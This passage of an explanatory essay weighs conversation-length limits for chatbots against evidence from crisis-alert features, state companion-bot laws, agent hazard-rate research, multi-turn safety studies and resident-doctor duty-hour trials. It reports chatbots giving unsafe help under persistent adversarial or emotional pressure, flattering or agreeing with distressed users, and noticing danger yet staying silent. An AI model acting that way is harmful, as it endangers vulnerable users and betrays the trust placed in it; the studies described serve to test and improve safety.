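In its sample alert, OpenAI tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe or for acting as a crisis responder. That is fair to a friend with no training, but it means the alert isn't a handoff in the hospital sense. Another person knows about the danger, but nobody has taken charge of it, and the user can presumably keep chatting. OpenAI warns that the feature is neither an emergency service nor a crisis response system. In August 2025 it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach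 directly through ChatGPT, which would be much closer to a live transfer, but its May 2026 announcements do not include one.

The feature also works only for people who have set it up. When an NPR producer opened ChatGPT for the first time, the app did not mention Trusted Contact. She asked about it by voice, and the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI replied that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type messages showing suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company said adoption was good but gave no figures.

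Suicide prevention specialists disagree somewhat about how useful Trusted Contact will be. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her organisation's peer support groups had asked for something similar so they could choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because people in that state often believe they are a burden on others. If Lockman is right, Trusted Contact may help least those people who, like Rottenberg, have told nobody else. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would offer it to every user before any emergency, much as a doctor's surgery asks each new patient for an emergency contact.

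Teenagers have less choice. A parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 can link their accounts, and alerts are then on unless the parent opts out. As with adults, a small team reviews each case that the software flags. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, without giving them access to the conversation. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI will notify the parent. The alerts can help only families that have linked accounts.

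OpenAI handles threats against other people separately. Reviewers can ban the user, and the company notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because these conversations are private. For teenagers, it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

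Risk triggers depend on what their designers chose to look for. In the same August post, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and says excitedly that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might even encourage the idea. This user has expressed no wish to harm anyone, so a detector for suicidal or violent language could easily miss them. A session cap would at least interrupt the conversation, although it would not stop the user from driving.

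### What twelve states require

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count includes California because of SB 243, since Newsom didn't sign Adam's Law until nine days later.

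All twelve require operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. Most bar operators from offering the chatbot in the state without one. Several also cover other dangers, including severe emotional crises, violence towards others and eating disorders. State lawmakers agree much more widely on a basic risk trigger than on a time cap.

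Most of these states require no response beyond a referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, as Tobey and colleagues explain.

Oregon's law is the most specific about what happens next. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal or self-harming thoughts or intent. The chatbot must then give the user contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis line. If the operator has identified the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead refer them to a youth line staffed by peers. If the user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise.

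As its second step, an earlier draft, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would have required the chatbot to keep repeating the referral until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. Like a fixed limit, this would have been easier to audit. But a person who has ignored the referral twice may well ignore it a third time, and may learn to hide suicidal thoughts to make the message go away. The final version provides less certainty, but it requires a response that clinicians might recommend.

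Even the final version of the Oregon law does not require a human to join the conversation. The chatbot provides the additional intervention, and the user has to decide whether to call. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) presents the law as a connection to human care, but users reach that care only if they follow the link.

Oregon's definition of a companion is also narrow. It covers only systems that simulate a relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise replies, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never raises an emotional subject on its own might fall outside the law, even if a user talks to it about suicide every night. Colorado's law is considerably broader, covering publicly available systems that primarily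 simulate human conversation.

Colorado's governor signed that law on 29 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires operators to have a protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm and to report annually to the attorney general. The protocol must refer users to crisis services such as hotlines, not to law enforcement, according to PolicyRisk's legislative summary. Supporters had argued that chatbots too often gave no referral. Healthier Colorado (2026) cited a national study in which more than 40 per cent of young people who sought mental health advice from AI had never been referred to professional help or crisis resources. Some of them may have wanted only advice about exam nerves, so the figure does not measure missed emergencies.

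Colorado must still settle what counts as a repeated sign. A draft rule from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) includes recurring indications of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk, and the department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. The wording will matter to engineers because two despairing messages in one evening probably call for a different response than two in one year, and an operator can only count messages months apart if it keeps a record of what its users confide.

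### Privacy, hidden thresholds and self-grading

The most obvious objection, loss of privacy, comes from that record. Unlike a timer, a risk trigger needs software to analyse intimate messages and, in serious cases, strangers to read them. Some users will respond by confiding less. The harm then goes beyond privacy, because a detector cannot respond to thoughts that users keep to themselves.

Defenders reply that the model has to process the messages anyway to answer them, so most of the added intrusion comes when a person reads them. OpenAI limits this intrusion by reviewing only flagged cases, restricting what its reviewers can see and keeping transcripts out of its alerts. Adults also choose who receives the alert. These safeguards are reasonable, but the promise to warn users before a review is part of the Trusted Contact feature. OpenAI makes no similar promise in describing how it investigates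 possible violence, where a warning might defeat the purpose.

Outsiders also cannot tell where the thresholds are. OpenAI's reviewers look for a "serious safety concern", but the company has not said publicly how they distinguish it from a lesser one. The best argument against publishing a threshold is that it would mean little without the detector that produces the scores, and might help people stay just below it. Publishing results would be more useful. Oregon will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a low count could mean that few users were in danger or that the detector missed most of those who were. Regulators could learn more by running every company's system on the same test conversations.

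At present, the companies mostly assess their own products. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. The experts' involvement makes the figure somewhat more credible, but OpenAI both defined the desired behaviour and measured the shortfall. Child safety specialists objected to this kind of assurance when the company launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, telling Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted.

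Tests by outsiders have produced less favorable results. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that advised OpenAI on its parental controls, called them a good starting point. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the group's own assessment a year later set off only two parent alerts in 450 prompts, a finding that OpenAI disputes. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help, a problem that an audit of detection alone would have missed.

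## The case that an AI assistant does not tire, and what the measurements show

If an AI assistant were as safe at turn 200 as at turn 1, nobody would need to limit the length of its conversations to protect their quality. Opponents of duty limits think developers can build such an assistant, because nothing in a language model wears out.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into a reply, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The same text therefore gives the same chance of each possible reply, whether it built up over six hours or someone pasted it in a second ago.

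If a model fails at turn 200, the cause must therefore be the text or the training. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request at first and gives in the fortieth time. Its developer probably trained it on too few examples of persistent users. This can be fixed without counting hours. The developer can correct the mistake for everybody at once by training a better model, whereas a hospital can't train its residents to stop needing sleep. Until the better model arrives, starting a fresh context removes the forty requests.

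This is a good argument against copying a doctor's shift limit, but it may support turn limits more than its supporters intend. Microsoft's first turn cap on Bing gave users a fresh context after every fifth turn. If clearing the text makes a model safer, the remaining question is whether to clear it on a schedule, and that depends on whether the hazard rises as a conversation gets longer.

### The half-life of an AI agent

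AI agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, without a person directing each one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recorded how often agents completed tasks of different lengths. They measured a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it, and found that agents succeeded less often on longer tasks.

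Toby Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under a constant hazard, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, however much of the task it has already done. Its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, h was 59 minutes. Such an agent would complete about half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

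If an agent's risk of failing in the next hour is the same however long it has worked, replacing it with a fresh copy after five hours would not reduce that risk. Ord suggested that a long task may consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

A constant hazard did not fit the data perfectly. Under one, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of its half-life, but METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts, which suggests that the hazard is high at the start of a task and falls later.

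By February 2026, Ord had abandoned the original hypothesis for this reason in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. Its hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. At that value, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the work doubles in length. Taken literally, this would make a duty limit counterproductive, because every restart would return the agent to the part of the job where the hazard is highest.

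But the same analysis gave humans a k of about 0.37, so their hazard apparently fell even faster than the agents', even though humans tire. Either fatigue made little difference over the hours METR recorded, or the curve reflects something other than how a worker changes during a task.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

A mixture of easier and harder tasks is one likely explanation for a failure rate that seems to fall over time. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate falls by 28 per cent in the first ten minutes but by only 7 per cent between 100 and 110 minutes, because by then it has already failed almost all the harder tasks. Someone who saw only the combined curve would conclude that the agent became more reliable as it worked, even though its hazard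 stayed constant on every task.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if tasks differ in difficulty, a curve that seems to show a falling hazard is equally compatible with a constant or rising hazard within each task. Under Zhao's assumptions, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the true value is at least 0.6. A larger or more precise set of single runs would not resolve this ambiguity.

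Running each task more than once helps show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails inconsistently. Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks. It might complete the same half every time, or it might complete each task on half of its attempts. One run per task gives the same success rate in both cases, but a second run shows whether the same tasks fail again.

Zhao turned this into a test. Two runs of a task together carry twice the accumulated risk of one run. A single run has to be twice as long to accumulate the same risk if the hazard is constant, but less than twice as long if the hazard rises. In the Weibull model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds, so researchers can estimate k by comparing the success curves for pairs of runs and single runs.

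Zhao applied the test to two overlapping sets of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, the results for each of the five strongest agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, suggested a rising hazard. Their estimated multiplier was typically about 1.3, below the 2 that a constant hazard would give.

The results from the newer set were less clear. Most of the strongest agents again seemed to have a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks, but the evidence disappeared when Zhao separated tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

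Even a solid result would not show that agents deteriorate as they work. A four-hour task may be more than twice as hard as a two-hour task, and METR's data don't include the same task at two different lengths. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the opening portions of one long task, which would separate the effect of deterioration from that of difficulty.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that an agent's risk of failure accelerates over successive steps, and that performance sometimes collapses within 16 steps. From the average reliability of each step, the paper projects that the success rate falls from 42 per cent for work of 8 steps to 24 per cent for work of 100.

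The constant-hazard argument is therefore unproven for agents, as is its opposite. It also applies only loosely to conversation, because a fatal error in a program usually spoils the task, whereas an unsafe reply stays in the context while the user keeps talking. METR's tasks also had no user who became more distressed or insistent as the work went on.

### What OpenAI has reported about its own models

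OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, explaining that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It published no failure rates, but the admission is still valuable because it went against the company's interest and OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher.

OpenAI's later reports support the view that a better model would solve the problem. They show a larger improvement in two months than any change to training could produce in doctors' night-time performance. In October 2025 OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders judged 91 per cent of the new model's responses acceptable, up from 77 per cent. On conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms,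 the figure rose from 27 to 92 per cent.

OpenAI also tested the new model on long conversations based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" and said that the new model's safety held up better than its predecessor's as conversations grew longer. OpenAI did not explain whether the figure refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 95 per cent chance of being safe, about 92 per cent of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply.

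In May 2026 OpenAI reported a 50 per cent improvement for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, so its earlier models cannot have been nearly perfect on its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model that September, describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In one test, automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and it also improved on conversations in which no single message revealed the user's harmful intent.

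These reports compare an old model with a new one. The new model can be safer than the old one at every conversation length and still be less safe at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the reports do not establish that the problem has gone away. To establish that, OpenAI would have to publish one model's failure rate at different points in a conversation.

Long runs can also expose faults that shorter tests miss. In 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Opponents of duty limits can fairly point out that OpenAI fixed the fault without capping the length of the work, although it found the fault only because someone was watching the model.

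### Fifty-one replies under pressure

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) contains the clearest published curve of safety against conversation length. Salmani and Lewis tested three models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, all open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters. Each conversation began with one of two harmful prompts. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing that harmful aim. A separate classifier labelled each of the assistant's replies safe or unsafe.

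Salmani and Lewis measured a conversation's length by its depth, the number of messages after the opening prompt, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 its fifty-first. For shorter conversations, they generated two alternatives for every message and followed every branch to depth 11, which gave 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and prompt. The number of branches doubles with each message, so they could not follow them all in longer conversations and instead sampled 2,500 conversations per model and prompt, up to depth 101.

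| Model and prompt | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply (depth 11) | Safe at fifty-first reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt 1 | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt 2 | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt 1 | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt 2 | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, prompt 1 | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, prompt 2 | 100% | 52% | 36% |

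The decline began around depth 3 or 4, at about the second reply. On average, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points over the five replies after the first and by another 19 over the next 45. About 70 per cent of the total fall would therefore have happened before a cap of six turns took effect.

The table does not prove that the hazard rises with the length of a conversation. The hazard is the chance that a conversation gives its first unsafe reply at a given turn, but Salmani and Lewis kept each conversation going after that reply, so the table also reflects later replies. If every conversation had a constant hazard of 12 or 13 per cent per turn, and gave only unsafe replies after its first, the average share of safe replies would still fall from 96 to 49 per cent in five turns, as it did in the experiment. At that rate, almost none of the fifty-first replies would be safe,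 yet about 30 per cent were. Some conversations must have returned to safe replies, been less likely to fail from the start, or become less likely to fail as they went on.

Salmani and Lewis found signs that the earlier conversation affects the assistant's replies. After about depth 30 to 40, the classifier judged roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the assistant's replies continued to get worse. If the assistant had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions made further compliance more likely. They also mention that other researchers have found that language models use information unevenly across a long context and readily go along with the user's position, but their own experiment was not designed to test either tendency. Another possible explanation is that a message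 that looks harmless to a classifier may still serve a harmful aim.

The researchers describe the result as a loss of safety when the user persists, not as an effect of conversation length alone. The models are small by current standards, two prompts cannot represent all harmful requests, and a different classifier might label some replies differently. The study shows that a safe first reply is poor evidence that the sixth will be safe if the user keeps pushing, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT fails after an evening of ordinary conversation.

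### Vulnerable users and the effect of one reply

People in distress may put a chatbot under a different kind of pressure without meaning to. To study this, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a testing system called SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement with a false belief or permission to do something risky. Another model played each of the resulting 30 users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

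The simulated users stayed in character but had instructions to draw out unsafe behaviour. Each conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. An automated judge scored each chatbot's behaviour from 1, for no concern, to 10, for clearly harmful. Twenty-seven doctors also rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, so the judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, though only moderately.

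Concerning behaviour increased over the turns, most steeply with users showing signs of mania or psychosis. Because the judge scored each exchange separately for this analysis, the increase was not simply a reaction to bad replies earlier in the transcript. But the average conceals four different patterns:

- In low-risk conversations, scores hardly rose at all.
- With gradual escalation, concern built up over many turns.
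- With early escalation, it appeared after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, it rose and then declined.

A cap might help when escalation is gradual, but it would usually come too late when escalation happens early, and it could cut off a conversation that was about to recover.

Scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 1.02, almost the minimum possible, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All of these models now have successors, but the comparison is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the problem without limiting conversation length.

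The chatbots' behavior also depended on the user, and was significantly better when the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things. The researchers also took 766 conversations that had ended early and continued them to ten turns. The average score for the whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, so the extra turns added little, but this may be because most of the harm these users could provoke had already occurred.

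Two further experiments each changed a single message and kept everything before it the same. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply, with a score of 7 or more, in each of about 500 conversations. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before that reply to make it calmer, while keeping the same character and situation. The chatbot's new reply was much safer. In the other, they replaced the bad reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply was also safer, and over the following five turns the scores stayed about 0.4 points lower than in otherwise identical conversations that kept the bad reply, without the benefit noticeably fading.

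This last result counts partly against both sides. The two versions of each conversation had the same number of turns, so the difference came from their content. But the result also shows how a long conversation can become more dangerous, since one bad reply raises the risk in later ones. The effect was small on a ten-point scale, and clearing the whole context might have helped more or less than changing one reply.

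### When a teenager pushes back

The newest models have the same sensitivity to pressure. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, in 32,555 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns with users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 situations and chose points at which the teenager might react in different ways. At each point, the researchers copied the conversation and gave each copy a different reply from the teenager. The copies had the same history, so any later difference could be due to the reply.

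In one comparison, the chatbot had refused a request or set a limit, and the teenager either accepted this or used emotional pressure to keep asking. Emotional pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 points for diagnosing a mental health condition and 9.7 points for advice on medication. In another comparison, the chatbot had suggested seeking help from someone else. When the teenager declined, failures to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points.

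Mock and colleagues repeated the tests with an instruction that told the chatbot the user's age and asked it to put safety first and avoid encouraging dependence. The 17.6-point rise shrank to 1.6 points, but pushing back still raised failures on mental health diagnosis by 9.9 points. Overall, the failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. These rates are deliberately strict, since a chatbot failed a criterion for a situation if it failed in any version of the conversation. A few sentences of instruction almost eliminated some weaknesses but barely reduced others, such as failing to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots still did in 52 per cent of the relevant cases.

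The researchers could look for the cause of a failure when a chatbot showed its reasoning. Some chatbots had recognised the danger but decided not to mention it, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. This was an error of judgement that better training might correct, whereas a tired doctor might overlook the danger altogether.

More conversation can also make a chatbot safer. In its reasoning, the chatbot treated a warning sign as a safety concern in 69 per cent of cases in the opening turn, and in 89 per cent after the teenager had fully explained the situation. Ending a conversation early could prevent a user from giving the chatbot the information it needs to respond well.

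Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how quickly different kinds of pressure lead a model to breach a boundary. They created 50 virtual patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. Each conversation stopped at the first breach, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine or taking on the role of a doctor. The measurement is therefore closer to a hazard rate (the chance of a first breach at each turn) than to a count of safe replies.

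When the patients followed a fixed script that gradually became more difficult, the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average. When they adapted to each reply and pressed on any weakness, it came at turn 4.64. Breaches were about equally common under both methods, and the most common kind was an unwarranted promise of certainty. A turn cap that was safe with the scripted patients would therefore have been too high for the adaptive ones. Even the later figure is weak evidence that a model tires, because the hardest questions came later in the script. In one example, the first six turns were small talk about a patient's job in a café.

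### Separating length from what fills it

Researchers could measure the effect of length alone by holding ordinary conversations about recipes, homework and holiday plans, then sending the same dangerous or ambiguous message after 5, 50 or 500 turns. If replies got worse as conversations lengthened, neither pressure nor a vulnerable user could be the cause. Randomly varying the earlier subjects would show whether the amount of text mattered or only certain kinds of text. None of the four studies of simulated users makes this comparison. Only Salmani and Lewis went beyond 20 turns, and their user was hostile throughout.

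Records of real conversations can't easily replace such an experiment, because people who talk to a chatbot for five hours differ from people who leave after five minutes. More of them may be lonely, distressed or determined to get round a refusal. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard seem to fall, but mixing calm and distressed users could make it seem to rise. If only the distressed users stayed for hours, late turns would look more dangerous even if the model's safeguards never weakened. This may partly explain OpenAI's admission about long conversations, although its description of degraded safety training suggests that the company also saw a fault in the model.

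The experiments establish that persistence, vulnerability and earlier replies affect safety. SAFE-Teen isolates the effect of the user's reaction, and SIM-VAIL isolates the effect of a single chatbot reply. There is comparatively little evidence that harmless text weakens safeguards, but it would be premature to conclude that such text has no effect, especially over hundreds of turns, where the operator's instructions become a tiny share of the context.

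A limit can be useful even when it measures the cause of failures only indirectly. Hours on duty, for example, are a rough but reasonable guide to a doctor's sleepiness. A chatbot's turn count is a worse guide to danger, because a programmer can have 300 calm turns while a user in a manic episode may draw out a harmful reply in three. A turn cap might prevent some late failures, since pressure and earlier mistakes can build up over a long conversation, but many of the failures in these studies happened before any cap that users would tolerate.

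Opponents of duty limits are right that the model does not tire, and they have good evidence that training can make it much safer. But they have not shown that current models are equally safe at every conversation length. Until they do, developers could intervene at the first sign of trouble instead of after a set number of turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest a classifier that checks each turn for early escalation and has concerning replies rewritten before the user sees them. This would use the one intervention in their study that made later replies safer, without interrupting the programmer's conversation.

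## What happened when doctors' working hours were capped

Doctors tire, so duty limits ought to be easier to justify for them than for chatbots. American hospitals have had several such limits since 1989, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials, with mixed results. One trial found that doctors made fewer serious errors on shorter shifts, two national trials found that patients did about as well when doctors could work longer shifts, and another found that shorter shifts led to more errors.

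### From Libby Zion's death to the 16-hour limit

Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital in March 1984 while tired residents were looking after her. Her death prompted New York to restrict residents' hours in 1989, according to *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education*. In 2003 the accrediting council, the ACGME, began to enforce nationwide limits of 80 hours a week and 30 hours in a row.

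Programmes could average residents' weekly hours over four weeks to meet the limit, so a resident could work 100 hours in one week and 60 in the next. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that the scheme allowed up to 88 hours a week, with no fines for programmes that broke the rules and no protection for residents who reported them.

In 2008 the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that no resident work more than 16 hours without sleep. The ACGME partly followed this advice in 2011 by limiting first-year residents, known as interns, to 16-hour shifts. But the Academy had also said that hospitals would need more resources to cover the lost hours. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ACGME set no firm limit on workload and provided no money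 for extra staff. In 2017 the ACGME reversed the policy and again allowed interns to work 24 to 28 hours in a row.

Few people on either side of this debate doubted that sleep loss impairs performance. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which people who had been awake for less than 30 hours scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on a wide range of tests, enough to take an average performer to about the seventh percentile. The effect was smaller in doctors than in other people. But nurses, senior doctors and pharmacists may catch a tired resident's mistake before it harms the patient, so the paper recommends separating studies that count errors from those that count injuries or deaths.

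### A fourth intern in Boston

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports the trial most favourable to shorter shifts. The trial ran from July 2002 to June 2003 in two ten-bed intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and compared the interns' traditional schedule with one that had no shifts of 24 hours or more.

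On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns staying overnight. Each was scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and each was scheduled for 60 to 63 hours a week. One worked from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., and another worked from 9 p.m. to 1 p.m. the next day. The overlap gave them an hour to review the patients together under a senior resident's supervision.

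Every intern worked both schedules, one in each unit, and the researchers randomly assigned one schedule to each unit. Doctors followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in all, while nurses searched the patients' charts. These observers knew which schedule was in use, so two other doctors who did not know classified each suspected error. They counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

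Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, or 26 per cent fewer. In a full ten-bed unit, that would mean one fewer serious error about every three days. Diagnostic errors fell most sharply, from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review from a Japanese perspective, mistakenly applies this 5.6-fold difference to all medical errors.

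Most of the avoided errors would not have hurt anyone. On the traditional schedule, someone intercepted about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached the patient, and many others did no detectable harm. That left 20.9 harmful errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 16.5 on the new schedule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial was much too small to settle whether the new schedule reduced harm, as it had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent difference in harmful errors.

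Barger and colleagues surveyed a larger, national group of interns for *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, asking them every month about their shifts, their mistakes and whether they had nodded off at work. Interns who worked long shifts reported more injuries to patients that they attributed to fatigue. According to the commentary *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, this was true even of interns who averaged 65 hours a week, well within the 80-hour limit, and of those who had only one to four long shifts a month. This suggests that a weekly cap alone leaves much of the danger in place. But an intern who has just worked all night may be quicker to blame fatigue for a mistake, so the survey is weaker evidence than the Boston trial.

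The Boston researchers avoided workload compression, which means fitting the same work into fewer hours of staff time, by adding a fourth intern. If a unit has P patients and N interns who each work h hours a week, an average of Nh/168 interns are on duty at any moment, so each has 168P/(Nh) patients. Cutting h from 80 to 63 with three interns would give each of them 27 per cent more patients. With a fourth intern, Nh rises from 240 to 252 hours, and each has slightly fewer patients. Hospitals that follow a national limit have to find the extra doctors themselves.

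### Two national trials of flexible hours

The FIRST trial, published in 2016, tested the 16-hour limit in surgery. Researchers randomly assigned 118 general surgery residency programmes to follow the ACGME's rules or to use more flexible ones, as PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017) explains. They found no difference between the two groups in patient deaths or serious complications. The ACGME dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017.

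A similar trial in internal medicine, iCOMPARE, ran in the academic year 2015–2016. It compared 32 programmes with flexible hours to 31 with the standard rules, according to NHLBI's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)*. The flexible programmes kept the 80-hour week but did not limit the length of interns' shifts or require time off between them. To measure safety, the researchers followed patients aged 65 and a half or older who came to hospital with one of 17 conditions.

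In the flexible programmes, the share of these patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6 per cent in the year before the trial to 12.5 per cent during it. In the standard programmes, it fell from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent. The drop was about 0.4 percentage points larger under the standard rules.

The researchers still called flexible hours "noninferior", meaning that any increase in deaths was probably smaller than a limit they had set in advance. The limit in iCOMPARE was one percentage point, or one extra death per 100 patients. After allowing for chance, the worst plausible difference was 0.93 points, so flexible hours narrowly passed. The trial makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, but it does not establish that long shifts are harmless. Flexible hours failed the same test for readmissions within 30 days and for prolonged hospital stays. Landrigan and colleagues also thought that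 iCOMPARE had too little statistical power.

One reason for the small difference may be that the two groups of interns slept almost the same amount. *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner, Asch and colleagues, 2019) tracked 398 interns for two weeks with wrist monitors. Those in flexible programmes slept 6.85 hours a day on average and those in standard programmes 7.03, a difference of about ten minutes. The Boston schedule had given interns nearly an hour more sleep a day. The flexible rules allowed longer shifts but did not require them, and both groups were still limited to 80 hours a week.

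Basner and colleagues also gave the interns a short reaction-time test. Interns in flexible programmes had slightly fewer lapses on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a meaningful loss of alertness.

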